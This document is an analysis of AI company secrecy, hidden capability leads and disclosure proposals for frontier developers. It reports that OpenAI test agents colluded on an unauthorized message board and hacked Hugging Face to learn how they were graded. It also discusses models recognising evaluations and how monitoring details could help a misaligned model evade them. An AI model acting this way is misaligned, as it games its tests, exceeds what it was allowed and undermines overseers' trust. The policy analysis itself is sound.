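A company is also weaker than a country. It has no army, its data centers need electricity from a grid that others run, and it buys chips from suppliers who can stop selling. One researcher told Field and colleagues that if a company kept a research-capable model to itself, the "US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". Taking over a company with a large lead would protect the public from that company, but the government would then hold the lead and could misuse it.

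Today's models also fall short of running an organization. When Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Software can give a company power without an army, though. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like those that attacked the Hugging Face platform in July might be able to take over the whole internet by infecting its computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was warning about agents that act against their developer's wishes, but a developer that could direct such agents would have a weapon that few governments could match. (It would also have to keep control of them, and Lifland and colleagues don't expect companies to be able to do that with AI that can replace their best researchers.)

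Governments would have the advantage if they acted early, while they still had better weapons and could shut off the electricity. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because it knew the models existed.

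## Whether a large lead could stay hidden

Rivals and governments can restrain a company that is pulling ahead only if they know about its lead. People who doubt that any company could get decisively ahead usually assume that others would notice a big lead. A frontier developer employs thousands of people, sells products, buys huge numbers of chips and wants to impress investors, so they reason that somebody would surely talk or the company would boast. If so, governments have little reason to make developers report their progress.

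In 2026 a good deal did come out about models that the public couldn't use. But most of it concerned the gap between what a company had and what it sold, and that alone doesn't show who is ahead. Suppose companies A and B have each released a model, and *R* is how far along it is, in months of ordinary progress. Each also has a private model that is *h* months further on. A's real lead is

$$(R_A - R_B) + (h_A - h_B)$$

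Outsiders can measure the gap between companies' released models. In mid-November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models were about level. But outsiders have to guess how much progress each company is holding back. If each could be holding back up to ten months of progress, either could be as much as ten months ahead.

### What staff let slip

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working at a frontier company would be about as informative as getting the public news and rumors 2.5 months early. Company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer. But Buck talks to these companies' researchers all the time, and some of them occasionally reveal what sound like important secrets. A state official, like most people, starts with much less information, so the delay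 for them is longer.

Employees who leave an AI company take their knowledge with them, but it soon goes out of date, and many of them join another AI company, so rivals learn more this way than the public does. Rivals can still misjudge each other. Buck has heard that OpenAI was secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, but that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

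Outsiders also learn from gossip that a project exists long before they learn how good it is. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had something called Q* that could do grade-school math. Outsiders didn't find out what the method could do until OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later. Anthropic's Mythos model first became known through a leak. In *Claude Mythos*, a Bankless podcast episode about the model, one host supposed that it might be "two orders of magnitude" better than Claude Opus 4.6. The host thought this estimate was conservative, though it isn't clear what a model a hundred times better would be like.

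Buck expects gossip to dwindle if AI speeds up one company's research and that company pulls ahead, which is when outsiders would need it most.

### How long releases lag

A released model shows what a company could do some time ago. The first three delays below are Buck's figures. The last comes from the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose remarks the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported on August 19, 2026.

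| Model | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Main training finished | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Q* already existed | Release | At least 10 months |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use began | Anthropic published test results | 1 month |
| Metis (Anthropic) | Training finished in February 2026 | Still unreleased on August 19 | More than 5 months |

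Buck thinks competition has made companies release models faster, but the SemiAnalysis founder thinks the gap between public and private models is growing. The founder is also an outsider, so his account of Metis is closer to rumor than to documented fact.

Sometimes a company announces a private model itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a "Model 2" that the company would use only internally. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress. It had improved much more on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give it many general skills. Someone who saw only the index score would have underestimated how well Model 2 could do research, the one job that could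 make Anthropic's lead grow.

### Hiring, chips and revenue

Outsiders can see a company's job advertisements within days, but a large lead could either raise or lower hiring. A company whose models do research may need fewer researchers, as one professor told Field and colleagues. It may also want more of them, since each one gets more done.

Data centers are much harder to hide because they take a long time to build and need a lot of power. Outsiders often know about a company's new computing capacity before the company can use it, but they learn only the total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. In a second version, the shares are 19% and 51%. Someone counting chip deliveries couldn't tell the two versions apart, although the first does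 more than three times as much research. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish this split and have an independent auditor check it.

Better methods don't show up in purchases at all. Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had needed little computing power, and backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring computing power in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there replied that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest Claude models may still have used more.

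A company that wants investors' money has good reason to tell them about a big lead, but they can check mostly its revenue, which listed companies report some weeks after each quarter ends. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Gemini, grows 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If OpenAI always grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic always grows tenfold, their combined growth still rises from 4.8-fold to 7.8-fold as Anthropic goes from a fifth of the total to two thirds.

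### Proofs from models nobody could buy

In 2026 the public saw the abilities of private models most clearly in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

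On October 5, 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could be much faster than the known ones at finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, or at finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model proved both assumptions false, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened its proof.

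On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026).

From each proof, outsiders could infer that the company had a model at least good enough to produce it, with whatever help it got. They could be very sure of this, because other people had checked the proofs. But they couldn't tell how much better than that the model was, or how often it failed. If a model solves each hard problem with probability *p* and the company tries *n* of them, the chance of at least one success is

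$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves 1% of such problems has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 tries. A model that solves 30% has nearly the same chance after eight. The public sees one famous proof in both cases. (Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, which is better evidence, though it would be better still with the number of failures.)

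Outsiders also couldn't tell how long the company had had the model. They couldn't easily compare the companies either, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to different problems. Once one company has published a proof, outsiders can't test its rival on the same problem, since the answer is public. A company can also be ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering, as OpenAI was with GPT-6 Astra.

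These announcements support the sceptics in one way, because both companies chose to reveal models they could have kept secret. But a company risks unusually little by publishing a proof, which brings it fame and gives rivals no training method. If the same model had found a much better way to train models, the company would have had a strong reason to keep that secret, and such a discovery could produce a large lead.

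### What Axios's sources could and couldn't reveal

Mills's report of November 24 drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, while others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all.

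With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that the models exist, and the companies don't dispute it in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

But "far more powerful" could mean three months of progress or a year and a half. Mills gives no test score, and many of the sources were worried about safety, so they may have stressed how strong the models were. Both companies had such models, so readers also couldn't tell whether either was ahead. In the formula above, *h* was large for both, and the difference could still have been zero.

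Accidents can also expose private models. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July. This kind of evidence appears only when something goes wrong outside the company, where others can see it.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several figures on how much AI helps its research, and they are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contribute eight times as much code per day as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that outsiders cannot interpret the company's staff survey without knowing the question and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report was little evidence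 about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

The August report shows how much can depend on wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

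Anthropic deserves some credit, since METR could find this out only because the company gave it access. But the public version left readers more confident than the company was. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about such reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

In November and December, OpenAI and then Anthropic published how their models' pretraining loss had fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. But the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, so a company could pull ahead there without any change in its loss curve.

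### Do researchers expect companies to keep their best models private?

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did.

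Twenty-five of the 182 researchers invited agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Some had written relevant papers or taken part in workshops, and others were personally recommended. Claude read the transcripts and sorted the answers into categories.

The sample is small and far from random. Even in a random sample, ten out of 20 would be consistent with anything from about 27% to 73% of all such researchers. The paper's abstract gives a different count, in which 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public, so some of these researchers may have assumed the government would still know.

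So the study is good evidence that people in the field take the possibility of secrecy seriously, but not of how likely it is. The reasons people gave may be its most useful part. A startup founder doubted that companies could afford to hold models back, because they "need to raise another $20 billion every year". But a PhD student pointed out that a company can keep its best model private and use it to train cheaper ones to sell, so it could earn money without revealing its best model to customers or rivals.

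### Patel's argument that the gap will widen

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies will increasingly hold back their best models unless the law stops them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he says companies should have to release a model before they use it to build the next one.

First, the same delay hides more when progress is faster, which is hard to dispute if research keeps accelerating.

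Second, the delay will grow, because releasing a model is a lot of work. The company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, satisfy its lawyers, and train the model to do things its own researchers don't need, like designing PowerPoint slides. All of this takes effort away from the next model. AI could do much of this work, though, so a company with better models might also get better at releasing them.

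Third, releases could become unpopular. Patel expects AI to start automating some white-collar jobs end to end within a year or two. If each new model puts more people out of work, companies may fear a reaction from voters or the government, which they could avoid by using the models privately. Secrecy might backfire, since people could be angrier about powerful models that a company had hidden.

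Fourth, customers will matter less to the companies. Patel thinks a company would earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more access to today's models. Patel supports this with a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). The fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. It also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

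These are one investor's estimates, and they don't show that the gap is growing, since Anthropic's staff could be making more use of models that anyone can buy. Customers also account for about two thirds of Claude use by these estimates, and they could switch to OpenAI if Anthropic stopped offering competitive models.

That commercial pressure is the best reason to doubt Patel, but it depends on the race being close. As Buck points out, a company confident that it is well ahead has less need to release its best model, because it can sell an older or weaker one that still beats everything else on the market. A large lead would therefore let a company stop making the product releases that the sceptics are counting on to reveal it.

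### Knowing there is a lead and knowing its size

The evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics on one point, that a company would struggle to hide for long that it had a model much better than the ones it sold. Knowing that such a model exists is enough for some checks. A government can ask to test it, and a legislature can call the company's executives to a hearing.

Some company is always ahead, so officials learn little from hearing that a lead exists. Before they do anything drastic, they need to know whether it is closer to three months or two years. If they ordered a company to stop whenever it was three months ahead, they would be issuing orders constantly, but if they waited for proof of a two-year lead, they might act too late. Rivals have the same problem when they decide whether to agree to slow down. The claim that nobody could secretly build a decisive lead is about the lead's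 size, which outsiders mostly couldn't see. SB 53 doesn't fill this gap, because the summaries California receives cover catastrophic risk and don't have to include how far ahead a company is.

METR got a closer look at Anthropic than any other outsider, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that after eleven weeks, METR still wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic were improving its models at closer to 1.3 times or 3 times its old speed. Over a year, against rivals that hadn't sped up, Anthropic would gain 3.6 months at the lower speed and 24 months at the higher one.

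## Which facts each argument protects, and from whom

The case for secrecy is stronger for some facts than others and depends on who would receive them, so it makes sense to consider each fact and recipient separately.

Only two of the four arguments depend on which facts would be disclosed: that disclosure discourages research, and that it helps foreign rivals. The argument that obeying the law is enough still allows legislators to require more disclosure. The argument that no company could get decisively ahead is a reason not to bother asking companies for information, but it doesn't identify any harm in their providing it.

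The table therefore covers only the innovation argument and the foreign rivals argument. "Both" means that both arguments support keeping the fact from that recipient, and "neither" means that neither does.

| Fact | Publication | Confidential report to government | Access for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Both, very strongly | Both, if officials want a copy | Both, if evaluators want a copy; neither, if they only run tests |
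| Training methods | Both, until rivals catch up | Both, weakly, because hackers break into agencies | Innovation, because an evaluator may later work for a rival |
| Training data | Both, for unusual sources and exact mixtures; neither, for a general summary | Both, weakly, for exact mixtures | Innovation, weakly, for exact mixtures |
| Capability of internal models | Both, weakly, until release | Neither | Neither |
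| Research speedup | Foreign rivals, weakly, for the figure; both, for the evidence behind it | Neither, for the figure; both, weakly, for the evidence | Innovation, weakly, for the evidence |
| Safety findings | Foreign rivals, for weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed | Neither | Neither |
| Serious incidents | Foreign rivals, for details an attacker could reuse | Neither | Neither |
| Internal governance | Neither, apart from security arrangements | Neither | Neither |

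Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy, but evaluators can usually test a model without copying its weights, by sending it questions while it runs on the developer's computers. Each side then has to trust the other. The developer, for example, could secretly substitute a different model, or keep the evaluator's questions and train on them.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this problem with hardware. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which a customer can run a program without the cloud provider reading the data or swapping the code. A fair test needs to protect both the developer and the evaluator in this way. In a well-known puzzle, two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their fortunes, and they can do it by giving their figures to a program that both have read. AI testing is harder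 because the program itself includes code that each side wants to keep secret. The developer's code runs the model, and the evaluator's code grades the answers.

In the row for internal capability, "until release" would have to become a fixed date for models that the developer never releases.

### What developers could say about internal use

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest 15 questions for developers to answer about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its systems, so a developer couldn't avoid them by releasing the model to the public.

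On capabilities, Charnock and colleagues would ask developers how their internal models differ from public ones, how the internal models score on tests of AI research and software engineering, and what share of the company's internal AI use goes to them. The answers would help outsiders notice a sudden jump in capabilities. But competitors could also learn about a new training run long before release, or become alarmed and speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay, with summaries instead of exact amounts of computing power.

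The usage questions cover what work the models do, whether they run unsupervised for seconds or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers would show how far a mistake could spread before anyone caught it. A detailed answer might reveal where in its training process a company had found a clever use for AI, so the public version could stay general. The share of changes that humans review seems safe to publish, since a rival couldn't use that figure to build anything.

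It is harder to decide how much companies should disclose about safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes how a model behaves from safeguards that catch it misbehaving. A developer can describe the training in general terms without creating a weakness, but a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an intruder or a misaligned model evade it. Disclosure laws in other industries never had to address the second risk. Yet outsiders can find faults that the company missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. Together, these points favor showing the details to a few experts and keeping them out of public reports.

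Governance covers who can use the models, which uses are forbidden, and how employees report concerns. Outsiders could use this information to judge whether a few insiders control a very powerful system. Anthropic has already disclosed one such rule, a 24-hour testing period before it made Mythos Preview widely available to staff.

The main risk to the company here is embarrassment, which neither argument in the table covers. But embarrassment can still do harm. A company that must publish its failings may look for them less, and a company with mediocre rules may excuse them by pointing to a competitor whose rules are worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep some findings confidential to encourage companies to cooperate. That may work for an evaluator who is trying to help, but it would be a bad rule for findings about a danger the company refuses to fix.

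If 15 answers are too many, they would start with four: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply to the internal models, which behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process humans review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. This request fits the confidential summaries California already receives, which could otherwise omit most of these answers.

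### Why research speedup is the hardest row

Figures on how much AI speeds up a company's research help a government estimate how quickly a lead could grow. The figures are also a business secret, because a rival could use them to judge how well the company's way of using AI is working.

A competitor that learns Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before doesn't learn how to do the same. The competitor might hurry, but models of AI races differ on whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can help companies hold back together. Anthropic has also let METR publish an estimate that the speedup is about twofold, and according to Charnock and colleagues it revealed an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. Anthropic evidently thinks it can tolerate such figures becoming public.

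But outsiders can't do much with the figure unless they know what caused the speedup. Take the model that Tadepalli used, in which software progress depends on labor (including AI labor) and on computing power for research. If progress becomes *p* times as fast while research computing power grows by a factor of *c*, then labor must have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p}{c^{0.45}}\right)^{1/0.55}$$

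Suppose a company's research progress has doubled. If its research computing power hasn't changed, labor has grown 3.5-fold, and AI must be doing much of the work. If computing power has grown by half, labor has grown 2.5-fold. If computing power has tripled, labor has grown only 1.4-fold, and the company has sped up mostly by adding chips. A government would worry more about a company in the first situation, because its speedup could continue without large purchases that outsiders might notice.

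So outsiders need *c*, but Anthropic doesn't want to publish that kind of information. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share with the public.

Because the formula requires only a ratio, a developer can say that its research computing power grew by half without saying how many chips it has. Charnock and colleagues suggest this kind of summary. Rivals could still learn something from the ratio, since a company that has tripled its research computing power is probably working on something big. It therefore makes sense to give the ratio to officials and evaluators, and to publish what they conclude from it and how sure they are.

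METR's assessment of Anthropic worked roughly like this, so readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. An official who could read the full version would be another check.

Developers may reasonably ask which officials would see their confidential figures. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might fear that its figures would reach people who wanted to punish it or help a competitor. The Commerce Department had already made Anthropic withdraw two models that year.

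None of the four arguments covers this fear, but it is a serious one. Congress could deal with it without requiring developers to tell the government less. It could limit who may read the reports and what they may use them for. It could also give the job of handling the reports to an agency that the White House can't easily direct.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious attempt to let outsiders see secrets without publishing them. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team that would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared the team to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors answer to the government and keep most of what they learn confidential, while Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish.

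He said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people who knew about the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators would take what they learned inside one company to another. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

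Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

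It is reasonable to fear that departing evaluators will take secrets to rivals, but that doesn't justify letting companies control evaluators' reports. An evaluator who wants to sell a secret has no reason to publish it first. Restricting whom evaluators can work for addresses the risk more directly. However, such restrictions can keep evaluators from seeing inside several companies and comparing them, and a company's own staff can still leave for a rival.

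Control over reports makes more sense when the report contains a secret. One person who knew about earlier dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator may think that a new training method is about to make a company's research much faster. The evaluator can publish the warning without describing the method, but skeptical readers will want to know why they should believe it.

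A company could have the right to remove the method but not to soften the warning. METR obtained roughly that arrangement earlier in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would cause harm inside the companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue operations, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. The arrangement therefore allowed findings that the companies would not have chosen to advertise.

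The company still decides which evidence is secret. If the two sides disagree, it would be better for someone else to read the passage in private and decide, as judges do with confidential documents in lawsuits.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. So Anthropic has come close to keeping Amodei's promise, at least with METR.

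A company can influence an evaluator in other ways. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but it pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). In September, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

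Companies can also refuse to give outsiders access. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute did test an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Companies can restore voluntary access as easily as they withdraw it, but outsiders may lose it when they most need it.

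### What outsiders found after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. Their researchers spent six days at the company over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of what the agents did, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

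The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

OpenAI could have counted the agents itself, but outsiders would have had good reason to doubt its account of why they attacked, because the company was to blame for the test. The motive matters for preventing another attack. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have hidden the answers better. Their willingness to attack a stranger's computers to find out how they are graded suggests a problem with what training has taught them to care about.

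Other companies could also learn from the findings. Amodei linked to METR's report when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and he gave the attack as one of two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to them. Disclosure helped competitors in this case, but it did so by teaching them how to avoid an accident.

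OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. The researchers said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they identified. Readers can't check that, and a change of emphasis can matter as much as a deleted sentence. Still, the published findings were alarming enough that OpenAI can't have softened them very much.

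Companies may be less willing to give future investigators access. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A developer that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep investigators away from its logs, and that reason is unrelated to innovation or foreign rivals. It also makes voluntary access least dependable after the worst incidents.

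### What the current proposals would reveal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) says in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that this would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. The proposal concerns the usage category and the row on research speedup, and the case for keeping such facts from the government is weak. But a description of how a company uses AI wouldn't reveal how much AI speeds up its research.

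*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The first two would mostly produce safety findings and facts about capability. Embedded evaluators would let a few people see nearly all the facts in the table.

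The last two principles would require more disclosure than they may seem to. To enforce a speed limit, a regulator or evaluator would have to know each developer's research speedup and which models do its research. One of Amodei's ideas is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer couldn't use a new model to help build a better one. To enforce that, someone would have to know when the developer finished the model and how the developer used it afterward.

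The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, calls for less. It is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the signatories called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It also leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

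Three of those layers operate inside the company, so outsiders learn from them only what the company chooses to share. The audits could reveal much more, depending on what auditors may see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing with their evaluators about this a week later.

Patel would change Amodei's waiting period to require a developer to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Anyone could then find out what the model can do by using it, without having to trust a report. Compared with a 90-day wait in private, the main extra delay would come from preparing the model for release.

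This goes further than any row of the table requires, because selling a model also lets rivals distill it. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign labs couldn't use them to build their own. But then the public couldn't measure the models' skill at AI research, the ability that matters most for a growing lead. Evaluators would still have to test it in private.

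The rule also covers only models that help build their successors, so a developer could keep a private model for hacking or trading shares and never have to release it.

Patel argues that if a model is too dangerous to release, a company shouldn't trust it to build the next generation, which he considers far more dangerous than releasing it. He compares this to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. The argument is persuasive if the company fears that the model will misbehave on its own, but less so if the danger comes from customers. A model that a terrorist could trick into helping with a bioweapon may be fairly safe among employees the company has vetted.

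### Small firms and paper compliance

Trade groups often object that disclosure duties fall hardest on small companies, and a fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For example, a reporting cost of $2 million a year would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the actual cost. They expect it to come mostly at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process, and to fall afterward for developers that already write safety reports.

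A revenue threshold like California's deals with most of this. Its weakness is that a small company might one day build a model as capable as the leaders'. A short confidential notice with a few of the priority answers would be a small burden for such a company, and the government could use it to decide whether to ask for more.

The worry about paperwork applies to companies of every size. A developer can submit 20 pages of reassuring prose every quarter, changing only the dates, and learn nothing from writing it. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models, and that companies may treat a list of suggested disclosures as the most they should ever reveal. One remedy they discuss is to base a report's length on how much has changed. A company with the same models and safeguards as last quarter could say so in a page, while one whose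 models had suddenly improved would have to explain why its safeguards were still good enough.

They also think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic, since the record helps only if somebody discovers the truth. The gap between Anthropic's public and private statements about its research speedup became known because METR could read both.

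Evaluators can produce paper compliance too, by running tests that don't measure the danger. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of safety tests and the independence of the people who run them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior under those conditions is weak evidence of good behavior in actual use. Logs from internal use are better evidence, but an evaluator can get them only from the developer.
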